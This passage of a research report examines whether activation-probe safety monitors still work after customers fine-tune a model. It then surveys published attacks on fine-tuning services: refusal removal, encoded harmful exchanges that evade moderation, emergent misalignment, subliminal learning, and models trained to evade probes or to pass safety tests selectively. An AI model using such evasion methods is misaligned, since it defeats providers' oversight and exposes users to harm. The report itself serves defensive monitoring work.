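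Duan tested four repairs in order of increasing effort: realignment, score recalibration, a small classifier fitted with a few labels, and full retraining of the probe with labels. Duan assigned each damaged cell the first repair that regained at least half of the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70.

The experiment covered 216 cells and three updates, with one map for each model, update and layer. Duan fitted the maps on prompts separate from the test prompts. The frozen probe needed no repair in 105 cells. Realignment was enough to repair it in the other 111: 51 for personal data, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high-stakes and 9 for refusal.

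The pass mark was lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.69 would count as repaired at 0.71. Realignment did much better than this on the two most damaged monitors. It restored the personal-data monitor to an AUC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 on the source model, and the harmfulness monitor to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951.

Duan used two controls to check whether almost any map would have helped. One was a random orthogonal matrix. For the other, Duan shuffled the pairs before fitting, so each activation from the derived model was matched with a different prompt's activation from the source model. Both made the probes much worse. The repair thus depends on matching the two models prompt by prompt.

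These results are more direct evidence of drift than the retrained probes, because the original probe recovers without new labels. The more demanding repairs on the ladder remain untested, however, because no cell needed them. Realignment did less well in *Fighting the Drift*, a later anonymous study that Shire and Kim cite. The study followed frozen probes through several training stages of two other models. Alignment without labels closed much of the gap between the frozen and retrained probes, but in some cases it did worse than the retrained probe or even the frozen one.

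Restoring a probe's AUC does not make its old threshold valid again either. In Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs, the frozen probes had kept enough of their AUC that they needed no repair by Duan's criteria. After realignment, the false-positive rate at the old threshold still missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine runs with ridge regression and in three of nine with Procrustes. Realignment needs no labels, but a provider would then have to reset the threshold on harmless prompts and measure recall on harmful ones, which requires labeled prompts.

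A probe that is less affected by fine-tuning would need less repair. Bakker and Louizos describe each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and train the probe on those angles. When they combined all six layers before calculating the angles, the average AUC loss after refusal training fell to between 0.001 and 0.012 on Qwen2.5-7B, and to between 0.033 and 0.042 on Qwen2.5-3B. Using one layer at a time helped on the 3B model but mostly made results worse on the 7B model. The combined design is promising for a provider with many customers, but they tested it on only one monitoring task after fine-tuning.

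### Predicting which monitors to retest first

Retesting every monitor at every layer after each fine-tune takes time, so Duan asked whether a provider could predict which monitors and layers are likely to fail and retest those first. The predictors use only information available before anyone tests the probe on the changed model, including the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's performance on the source model, and measures of how the source model's activations are arranged, such as the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts.

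Duan compared standard machine-learning methods with lookup tables, which predict the average loss in similar past cells. To make the test realistic, Duan held out one update, monitor, model or family of updates at a time and predicted the held-out results. The score is Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUC, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking.

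| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

The learned predictor beat the tables by the 0.05 margin Duan required in three of the four tests. It missed that margin in the fourth, on an unseen model, which is unsurprising because it had only two models to learn from. When a provider can retest only 30% of the cells, Duan reports that choosing them by the predictor's ranking finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives do.

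The results for unseen updates are probably too favourable. Duan treats the separate and merged forms of a LoRA adapter as different updates from different families, although their effects are nearly identical. When Duan left out one form, the other remained in the training data. The predictor also receives the update's purpose as an input, which can help it match the two forms, whereas a lookup table based on the update's name can't match them.

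A provider also cannot use the predictor to identify which customers to worry about, because none of its inputs comes from the derived model or the customer's examples. If two customers each order a LoRA fine-tune of the same model for general instructions, the predictor produces the same ranking of monitors and layers for both, whatever their files contain. Duan recommends using it to decide what to test first and says it must not replace the test.

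### What the 43% measures

The 43% for LoRA is a share of cells, so it doesn't mean that 43% of customers' fine-tunes break their monitors. Each fine-tuned model contributes 120 cells, from four monitors, six layers and five random samples. All 1,680 fine-tuned cells come from eight trained adapters, four for each source model. Duan's 95% confidence interval for LoRA, about 40% to 47%, treats 720 closely related cells as independent, so the real uncertainty is much larger. Retraining the safety adapter with three different seeds moved the median change in AUC by up to 0.024. Duan takes this as evidence that no single unlucky run caused the damage, but that variation is sizeable compared with a median loss of 0.037.

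A provider would also choose layers deliberately rather than at random. Shire and Kim used the layer where each probe did best on the source model, and none of their 18 comparisons or nine LoRA runs at those layers was stale by Duan's criteria. The median AUC loss in their LoRA runs was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's figure. Shire and Kim could not explain the difference, because the two studies used different models, data and training.

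The size of a probe's training set may affect how well it works after fine-tuning. Each of Duan's probes had thousands of weights to fit and fewer than 600 training prompts, while Shire and Kim used 3,200 prompts. Many weight vectors can separate a small training set, and some will rely on directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs. Neither study tests this.

Another possible reason is the choice of tokens that each probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined probes for a text's authorship before and after chat training. Probes that read the text itself changed little, while probes at the last position, where the model prepares its answer, carried over less well. Duan read only the last token, whereas Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averaged over the last eight tokens and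 found that AUC barely changed.

Duan's models are far smaller than the ones companies sell through fine-tuning APIs, and the probes are simpler than Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's. The high-stakes monitor uses synthetic prompts, but excluding that monitor raises the LoRA rate from 43% to 48%. All the fine-tunes used LoRA or QLoRA, so the benchmark does not cover full fine-tuning or reinforcement fine-tuning. None of the fine-tunes was hostile, and a customer trying to evade a monitor could weaken it more than these ordinary training sets did.

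Duan recommends revalidating probes by default after any fine-tuning of the weights. A provider would try realignment first, then use labels to retrain only the probes that remain stale. For quantisation, Duan advises low-effort spot checks instead of an exemption, because big drops were rare but did occur. The studies' disagreement is another reason to follow this advice. LoRA training lowered probes' AUC by about 0.01 in one experiment and by up to 0.10 in another, and no study has shown how to predict which result a particular customer's job will produce.

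## Two studies in which probes carried over to a changed model

Two studies from October 2026 report better results for frozen probes than Duan's benchmark does. Tsatsos applied ordinary probes unchanged to models that had been trained much more heavily than in a typical customer's fine-tuning job, and the probes' AUC barely changed. Bakker and Louizos designed a probe that can be transferred even between models from different developers. Both studies also contain failures, some of which AUC does not reveal.

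### Probes on distilled and chat-tuned successors

Tsatsos began with four base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. They came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion weights. Each had two successors with the same architecture. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by distillation (fine-tuning a model on text written by a stronger one), using about 800,000 examples.

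The probes learned to separate the unsafe prompts in XSTest from the safe ones. Both groups contain the same alarming words, so a probe that only spots those words does poorly. Tsatsos also tested each probe on kinds of prompt missing from its training set. The table gives the results and the angle by which training rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts.

| Source model | AUC on source model | Change on distilled model | Change on chat model | Rotation, distilled | Rotation, chat |
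|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 35° | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 | 35° | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 | 31° | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 | 31° | 17° |

A second test used OR-Bench, a separate benchmark with 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The changes there ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

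The frozen probes lost some accuracy, but the table doesn't show this because the successors were slightly easier to classify than the source models. New probes trained on the successors beat the frozen ones by 0.006 to 0.033 on XSTest, and by about 0.06 on OR-Bench for two of the chat models. The XSTest results are imprecise because they come from 450 prompts. The confidence intervals for the distilled models include losses of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that even these intervals are too narrow.

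### Why a rotated direction costs little

Tsatsos defined a model's safety direction as its average activation on unsafe prompts minus its average activation on safe ones. A 35° rotation of this direction need not be serious for a probe that measures the original direction, because the probe still captures cos 35°, or about 82%, of the difference between the two averages.

As in the worked example of a shifted score, suppose that both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread. If their means lie d′ standard deviations apart, then

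AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Suppose also that the activations form two round clouds of equal size. A linear probe measures only the component of an activation along its own direction. If training turns the line between the two clouds by an angle θ away from that direction, the distance between the means, as the probe measures it, shrinks by a factor of cos θ. The spread stays the same, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation:

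new d′ = old d′ × cos θ

The cosine falls slowly at first, to 0.96 at 17° and 0.82 at 35°, and reaches 0.5 only at 60°. AUC then falls by a smaller proportion than d′. On the distilled Llama model, a newly trained probe had an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. Multiplying by cos 35.1° gives a d′ of 1.71, or a predicted AUC of 0.886, and the frozen probe scored 0.897.

On the distilled models, all four frozen probes kept more of the separation than the formula predicts (88% to 98%, compared with a predicted 82% to 86%). Part of the rotation may have been perpendicular to the probes' weights, where it doesn't affect their scores. This explanation is tentative because two of the four probes kept less than predicted on the chat models.

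The rotation wasn't specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. The angle of rotation also didn't predict the change in AUC, so a provider can't measure the angle instead of retesting the probe.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

The results at a fixed threshold are much worse. Tsatsos used each probe's default threshold, a score of zero, which corresponds to an estimated 50% chance that the prompt is unsafe. On the source models, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful.

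On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless prompts. Three of the four source models had rates below 38%, so the false-alarm rate must have risen in at least three families. AUC on the same benchmark changed by at most 0.042. This is the shifted-score problem from the worked example, and it occurred even though the study's main result is that the probes still work. It would matter most to customers such as security firms or poison-control centres, whose users often ask alarming but legitimate questions.

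The threshold transferred even worse to new prompts than to a changed model. Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but on the same source models it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

The probes also respond partly to wording. A classifier given only short sequences of characters from the prompt had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes. On OR-Bench its AUC was 0.640, only 0.03 below that of the weakest probe. A provider could run a text-only classifier like this beside each probe to measure how much the activations add.

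### Describing a prompt by its angles to fixed examples

Tsatsos's probes were helped by the fact that each successor started from the source model's weights and so shared its coordinates, which independently trained models don't. When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activation vectors have the same length, the probes did no better than guessing.

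Their anchored probes avoid the problem by describing each input relative to a fixed set of examples, the anchors. Let h(x) be the activation vector for an input x, and let a₁ to aₖ be the anchors. The angle between the input and one anchor is

s(x, a) = arccos[ h(x)·h(a) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(a)‖) ]

and the probe receives the list of all k angles instead of the activations:

r(x) = [ s(x, a₁), s(x, a₂), …, s(x, aₖ) ]

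With 600 anchors, every model produces 600 numbers, however long its activation vectors are, and the tenth number always refers to the tenth anchor. If a second model's activations were an exactly rotated copy of the first's, the angles would be the same and the probe would give the same scores. The main version joins the activations from every layer into one long vector before computing the angles, so nobody has to match layers between models. To use the probe on a new model, a provider runs the anchors through that model once, without labelling anything.

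In the safety-monitoring test, six open-weight chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered prompts from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the probe had to predict the label from the chat model's activations.

| Probe | AUC, BeaverTails | AUC, Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on the same model | 0.965 | 0.886 |
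| Anchored, trained on the same model | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Anchored, trained on another model | 0.864 | 0.836 |

For the last row, Bakker and Louizos chose among the probes from the other five models by testing each on the remaining four, without using labels from the target model. The chosen probe's performance is impressive for one trained on a different model, but clearly worse than that of a probe trained on the target model. Recall falls more than AUC. In a related test on BeaverTails, where the probes read a model's activations as it judged whether its own answer was safe, transfer cut AUC from 0.941 to 0.840 and recall at a 10% false-positive rate from 82% to 60%.

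### Where anchored probes fail

Bakker and Louizos then tested three models from outside the original six. OLMo-3-7B did reasonably well, with AUCs of 0.792 on BeaverTails and 0.876 on Toxic-chat. Gemma-3-12B scored lower, at 0.630 and 0.726, and GPT-OSS-20B lower still, at 0.575 and 0.669. The BeaverTails figures are rough because only 1.0% to 4.8% of these models' answers were unsafe, or about two to ten answers in a test set of 200.

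A test on mathematics gives stronger evidence of failure to transfer. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a solution would be correct had an AUC of only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while an anchored probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.787. The information was therefore present in the angles, but arranged differently from what the transferred probes had learned. This may be because GPT-OSS-20B, unlike the models that supplied the probes, sends each token through only some parts of its network, but the experiment can't separate this from other differences between the models.

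Probes also did worse when the data changed along with the model. A probe trained on BeaverTails reached only 0.651 on another model's Toxic-chat answers, and one trained on Toxic-chat reached 0.796 on another model's BeaverTails answers. A customer's fine-tune is much closer to its source model than these models are to one another, but its traffic may differ from the provider's test data as much as these two datasets differ from each other.

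### Anchored probes after LoRA and QLoRA training

The most relevant test for a fine-tuning service is Bakker and Louizos's partial repeat of Duan's experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on BeaverTails examples, half of them harmless prompts with their original answers and half unsafe prompts with short refusals. The anchored probes that combined six layers carried over to the fine-tuned models much better than ordinary probes did.

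The results of this experiment don't fit well with the idea that anchoring helps mainly by cancelling a rotation. If it did, the best approach would be to run the anchors through the fine-tuned model, so that the anchors and the new prompts rotate together. But the good results came from keeping the anchor activations from the source model. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed them with the fine-tuned model, the combined probes did about as well in some cases and worse in others. For instance, after LoRA training on 512 examples, recomputing the anchors raised the loss on the 3B model from 0.036 to 0.065.

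Recomputing the anchors cut the worst average loss of single-layer probes on the 7B model from 0.130 to 0.067, but they still did worse than the combined probes. Combining layers may therefore matter more than measuring angles. The experiment did not include an ordinary probe trained on all six layers together, which would have shown whether a provider needs anchors at all.

### Truth probes on 30 persona fine-tunes

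In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B to tell true statements from false ones. They then made 30 LoRA fine-tunes of the model, each trained on 300 examples to play a different character, such as Charles Darwin. They trained a new probe on each fine-tune and compared its direction with the original probe's. The average cosine similarity was about 0.97, or an angle of about 14°.

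The old probe's average score fell from −0.89 on the source model to −1.24 on the fine-tunes, even though the direction hardly changed. A drop like this would matter for a monitor with a fixed threshold.

A longer form of character training, which combined preference training with fine-tuning on self-descriptions written in character, rotated the direction much further. So did training that produced emergent misalignment, where a model trained on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, misbehaves more generally. At a later layer, the cosine was 0.82 for the ordinary persona fine-tunes, about 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.40 for the longer character training.

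If the cosine formula held exactly, a probe on the last of these would keep only 40% of its separation. That estimate is probably too low, because two probes can have different weights even when the underlying signal is the same. But the old probe did miss a change in the character-trained models. The new probes gave lower scores to modern truths that people in the character's era would have rejected, and a behavioural test confirmed the change, with these models denying such truths more often.

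### The same features in a different pattern

Results from Galichin and colleagues may explain why a new probe usually works when an old one has failed. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and used them to reconstruct the activations of the corresponding chat models. The reconstruction error rose by 7 to 8 percentage points. About 5 points came from switching to chat data, and only 2 to 3 from switching to the chat model.

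The features that had been useful in the base model were therefore still useful, but they fired on different inputs. Galichin and colleagues found that, at tokens where the two models' activations had diverged, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. In a case study of Gemma-2-2B, they picked the 64 features in each model that responded most specifically to harmful instructions, and only five were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's 64 features cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, so those features did help produce refusals.

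Whether a frozen probe keeps working can depend on whether the features it relies on still respond to harmful prompts. The signal that probes detect can survive even when training directly targets it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes to guide fine-tuning, and new linear probes still separated harmful from harmless examples almost as well as on the source models, where the AUCs were 0.88 and 0.89. This is encouraging for a provider willing to retrain its probes, but it gives little evidence about whether the old probes still work.

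### Why the studies disagree

Three of the studies tested ordinary probes on XSTest, which makes their differences easier to isolate.

| | Duan | Bakker and Louizos | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | Chat model | Chat model | Base model |
| Training | LoRA and QLoRA for several purposes | LoRA and QLoRA on 256 or 512 refusal examples | Distillation or the developer's chat training |
| Tokens read | Last | Last | Average of last eight |
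| Layers | Six fixed layers | Six fixed layers | Chosen on the source model |
| Change in AUC | −0.001 to −0.010 (medians) | −0.05 to −0.10 (averages) | −0.011 to +0.027 |

The choice of monitor explains much of the apparent conflict between Duan and Tsatsos. Duan compared monitors on the same models, updates and layers, and the personal-data probe had big drops seven times as often as the XSTest probe. Tsatsos trained probes only on XSTest, where Duan's probes also held up. But the choice of monitor can't explain the larger losses that Bakker and Louizos found, since they also used XSTest.

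The effect of layer choice has been partly tested. Tsatsos's good results don't depend on picking favourable layers. With one fixed layer per family, the changes on the distilled models were still only −0.019 to +0.011. A simpler probe, which uses the safety direction itself, lost at most 0.030 at any layer. But layers can matter in other models. When Bakker and Louizos merely quantised Qwen2.5-3B, most of the damage to ordinary probes was in one of the six layers.

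**The effects of prompt format and token choice have been only partly tested.** A change of format can break a probe even when the model's weights stay the same. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a truth probe on plain text and applied it to statements in chat format. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUC of 0.92 at layer 56 but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. Tsatsos gave every model plain text, including the chat models, so the result may not hold for the format that customers use. In a small check by Duan, probes that read the response lost more AUC than probes that read the prompt. None of the three studies in the table compared the last prompt token with an average over several tokens, or chat format with plain text, on the same fine-tune.

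**The kind of training has been partly tested as an explanation.** The content of the training matters more than the amount. Training on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples did less damage than training on a few hundred refusal examples. Sturgeon and colleagues found very different rotations after different kinds of training. Shire and Kim found that the choice of dataset strongly affected false-positive rates. Their adapters left the activations unchanged before training began, which rules out the adapter software as the cause.

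It is unclear why refusal training did so much damage in Bakker and Louizos's experiment. Rotations like those Tsatsos measured would not be enough to explain it. Under the cosine formula, a probe that starts with an AUC of 0.99 falls only to 0.97 after a 35° rotation, and would need about 55° to fall to 0.91. One untested explanation is that the damage may have come from drawing the refusals from just five templates. Learning to start its answer with one of a few fixed sentences might strongly affect the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, where it prepares its answer and where the probes read the activations.

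It is also unclear whether probes carry over after reinforcement learning. Tsatsos tested the frozen probe on models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone, and its AUC changed by at most 0.002. But these models' activations were almost identical to those of the base models, so the test couldn't show whether a probe still works after a substantial change.

All three studies in the table measured AUC, so the metric can't explain why their AUC results differ. But AUC is calculated without a fixed threshold, so a probe that appears to transfer well could still fail in service. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on small numbers of examples, frozen probes at their old thresholds had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.602. This measure averages the accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, so guessing gives 0.5. Resetting the threshold using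 only harmless prompts raised the mean to 0.713. However, in one comparison on Llama, a reset improved accuracy in eight of twelve cases and reduced it in the other four.

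## Published misuse of fine-tuning services

Researchers have published cases in which a fine-tuning service produced an unsafe model, either by accident or because the person supplying the data wanted one. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to make eight adversarial fine-tunes of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with five harmless ones for comparison. All eight adversarial training files passed content moderation.

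Of the eight published cases, three removed the model's refusals, two hid harmful exchanges in encoded text, and three produced misbehaviour that the training data gave little sign of. The table also includes accidental loss of safety, which involves no attacker.

| What went wrong | Models and year of the experiments | What missed it | What changes for a monitoring guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety lost by accident | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 (2023), Llama 3.2 and Mistral (2025) | Screening of the training file | The model |
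| Refusals removed on purpose | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 (2023), OpenAI's GPT models (2025) | Screening of the training file | The model, and the share of harmful traffic |
| Harmful exchanges in encoded text | OpenAI's GPT models and Llama 3.1 70B (2025) | Screening of the file and of live text | The model and the language of the traffic |
| Broad misbehaviour from narrow data | OpenAI's GPT models (2025), Llama 3.3 70B (2026) | Screening of the file and, in some cases, standard safety tests | The model, and the kind of harm to look for |

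*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts attacks on these services by method instead. The table does not cover one of the survey's categories, in which attackers can use information the service returns about a training job to prepare attacks on closed models. Monitoring the customer's finished model would not reveal this, because the attacker never needs to use that model.

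### Safety lost by accident

In 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat on popular public datasets that contained nothing harmful. Both models then answered more harmful requests than before, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief on the work, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). Screening the training data for harmful content could not have prevented this.

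Newer models have the same weakness. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama and Mistral models on two public sets of general instructions. They ran each fine-tuning job with five random seeds and gave every resulting model the same 440 unsafe requests. Compliance rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset.

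The rise varied between jobs that were identical except for the seed. In the most extreme case, one Llama model complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%, a gap of about 40 requests. Some of that gap comes from randomness in how the models generate answers, but a release check with a limit between the two figures could still approve one job and block the other. A provider would need to repeat the test, and a customer who retrains on the same file would need a new test.

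Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on the same questions with answers that the model itself had written. This version complied with unsafe requests much less often, so most of the damage came from unfamiliar content rather than the fine-tuning process itself. This is a problem for providers because customers usually fine-tune a model to teach it something unfamiliar.

Compliance is also a crude measure of harm. On requests for hate speech, the Mistral model's answers became more toxic after training, while the Llama model complied more often without becoming much more toxic on average. One of Egler and colleagues' harmless fine-tunes, trained on Kashmiri text, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, but its answers were not especially helpful or coherent.

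In accidental cases nobody is trying to fool the monitor, so revalidation can re-establish the guarantee. But the monitor has more harmful answers to catch when the model refuses less often. Suppose the source model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the monitor independently catches 95% of them. Then 0.25% get a harmful answer past both safeguards. If fine-tuning cuts refusals to 50%, 2.5% do, ten times as many, although the monitor performs as well as before. A monitoring guarantee that ignores refusals would not reflect this increase.

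### Refusals removed on purpose

In deliberate attacks from the same 2023 experiments, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten openly harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it answer a wide range of harmful requests. The researchers got a similar result with small sets of examples that moderation tools did not flag. Stanford HAI concluded that a closed model with a fine-tuning API is much closer in risk to an open-weight model than the provider's control of the weights would suggest.

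Providers responded by screening training files, and OpenAI and Microsoft also began testing the finished models. Screening catches openly harmful files but may miss less obvious ones. In 2025, Egler and colleagues reused a method from the 2023 work for one of their hostile fine-tunes, and the training file still passed moderation.

A customer who removes refusals presumably plans to send harmful requests, so the traffic changes along with the model. This can help the provider, which can count alarms for each customer instead of judging each request alone. In the earlier worked example, the monitor's recall had dropped to 37%. If its misses were independent, it would have about a 99% chance of raising at least one alarm in ten harmful requests. But misses after fine-tuning are unlikely to be independent, because a shift that hides one request from the probe may also hide similar ones. A single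 alarm is also weak evidence of misuse, since harmless customers set off alarms too.

A text classifier is a good second safeguard here, because the harmful answers are in plain language.

### Harmful exchanges hidden in encoded text

That advantage disappears if the customer trains the model to read and write encoded text. Researchers first demonstrated this in 2024, and Egler and colleagues reproduced it twice on OpenAI's API in 2025. The fine-tuned model can refuse a harmful question in plain English but answer it in encoded text, so ordinary safety tests may find nothing wrong.

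*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested monitors on seven versions of Llama-3.1-70B, each fine-tuned on a different encoding. The researchers sent each version encoded harmful requests. OpenAI's text moderation tool caught none of the requests for six encodings and 0.2% for the seventh. A Claude model instructed to look for coded messages caught 46% to 100%, depending on the encoding. A linear probe caught 97% to 100%, including on three encodings absent from its training data.

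This is encouraging for activation monitors, but it doesn't show that a frozen monitor would work, because the researchers trained the probe on activations from several fine-tuned models, including hostile ones that used four of the encodings. A probe trained only on plain text had limited success with encodings it wasn't trained on, and adding even one family of encodings to its training data improved it greatly. A provider that trains its probe only on ordinary traffic therefore can't count on these detection rates.

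The test also included no harmless encoded requests, so a probe that had only learned to recognise encoded text would have scored just as well as one that recognised harmful content. Such a probe would be good enough for some providers, since few legitimate customers need a private code, but it would detect encoding rather than harm. The false-alarm rate on a customer with unusual but innocent text remains unknown. The researchers also did not test attackers who adapt to the probe.

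They did find that the signal was spread across many directions. After removing the direction that the first probe used, they could fit another probe that worked almost as well, and they repeated this about 100 times before performance began to fall. Several probes on different directions might therefore be harder to evade than one. However, the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, which weakens this evidence because some of the directions may separate the datasets rather than harmful prompts from harmless ones.

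Larger models lose less of their ability when they work in encoded text, according to the same study. The two most complex encodings the researchers tried were too hard for Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers expect future models to manage harder ones. Providers therefore can't rely on encoded answers being too poor to be dangerous.

### Emergent misalignment

A model with weakened refusals complies with harmful requests, while one with emergent misalignment can give harmful answers to ordinary requests unrelated to its training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats and measures these as separate failures. Researchers reported emergent misalignment in 2025, and they still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

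The distinction matters for monitoring because most of the monitors described so far look for harmful requests. Google DeepMind's cyber probes read only the user's input, so they have nothing to detect when a user asks an innocent question and the model gives dangerous advice. A guarantee that a monitor catches 95% of requests for weapons could still hold for such a model without covering any of its new behaviour. The provider would need a monitor that reads the response and was trained on this kind of behaviour.

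Studies differ on how often fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open-source models, and the effect was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights. But providers can't assume that smaller models are safe. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial material raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Different training data may explain the different results, but neither experiment isolates its effect.

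The first of these studies also found that models usually learned the customer's task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. On closed services, where customers can't inspect intermediate copies of the model, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong run that was better aligned while fitting the training data equally well. The two findings are compatible if gentler training works by fitting the training data less closely.

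Zhang and colleagues also compared how fine-tuning shifted activations on the training prompts and on the broader evaluation prompts, and found moderate or high overlap between the two sets of shifts. Narrow training can therefore change the activations a probe reads even on prompts far outside the customer's field, so a provider that revalidates the monitor only on prompts from that field could miss the change.

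It is less clear how far emergent misalignment moves the particular directions that monitors use. In the Llama-3.3-70B experiment, the researchers added a direction associated with honesty from the source model to the misaligned model's activations. The share of honest answers rose from 46.2% to 79.4%, and they concluded that the training had not rotated the direction. That conclusion is too strong, because adding the old direction can still work when it only partly overlaps with the new one. Sturgeon and colleagues measured a partial overlap between truth probes before and after similar training, with a cosine of about 0.58, or an angle of roughly 55°. A frozen monitor with a fixed threshold needs a closer match than adding a direction does.

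### Subliminal learning and the limits of screening

Subliminal learning is even harder to see in a training file. A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up that model's traits, even when the outputs have no visible connection to them. Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that the inherited traits have included a liking for owls and for murder. Egler and colleagues produced a harmful GPT fine-tune this way in 2025. They consider such an attack unlikely because the attacker may need a misaligned model with the same architecture. An accident is easier to imagine, for instance if a customer trains a new derived model on the outputs of an older one without knowing that the older one is misaligned.

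Removing suspicious training examples may not prevent unwanted traits. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied such traits in a version of Gemini at Google DeepMind, including confusion about the date and blackmail in an artificial test. For these two traits, they found small sets of prompts that made no difference when dropped from the training data. The traits disappeared when a different model wrote the answers to those same prompts. If this holds for customers' fine-tuning jobs, asking which model wrote the training answers could be more useful than adding another content filter.

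The effect of a set of examples can also depend on the rest of the training data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that, in small models, data with little effect by itself could produce hidden misbehaviour as part of a larger set. They warn that auditing training data in isolation may miss such effects. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which the researchers found training data that made a small research model misaligned yet passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. They describe that monitor as one of several defences and suggest that such examples could help test and improve future monitors.

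These research responses support testing the fine-tuned model as well as the training file, but the public accounts do not describe any resulting change to a fine-tuning service.

### Customers who work against the monitor

A hostile customer can also make the finished model pass its tests. Egler and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that gave harmful answers to 4% of the prompts in a standard safety benchmark, but to 57% under conditions that its maker knew. A provider that measured recall only under the standard conditions would be measuring behaviour that the customer could switch off.

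McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues have trained open-weight models to evade activation monitors, including monitors fitted after that training. So a provider can't assume that retraining a probe on a hostile customer's model will restore the guarantee. High recall on test prompts supports a guarantee for customers who are not trying to evade the monitor. For customers who are, the provider needs evidence that doesn't depend on the fine-tuned model's activations, such as a text classifier, a review of the training file or a comparison with the source model's answers. Encoded text weakens the classifier and the file review, so none of the three is sufficient alone.

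### Incidents involving real offenders

All the cases above are demonstrations by researchers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's threat reports on real offenders describe other kinds of abuse, and there appears to be no public, confirmed case of a criminal or state group using a fine-tuning API to make a harmful model.

Nimmo (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that offenders were mainly adding AI to their existing methods. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are about scams, the targeting of individuals and covert influence operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas, from cyber operations to biological misuse, and abuse of fine-tuning services is not among them.

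Distillation is on Anthropic's list and is easy to confuse with fine-tuning abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes operators who extracted protected reasoning from OpenAI's models. Such material can help others train a competing model. The victim is the provider whose outputs are taken, and the new model runs where that provider can't monitor it.

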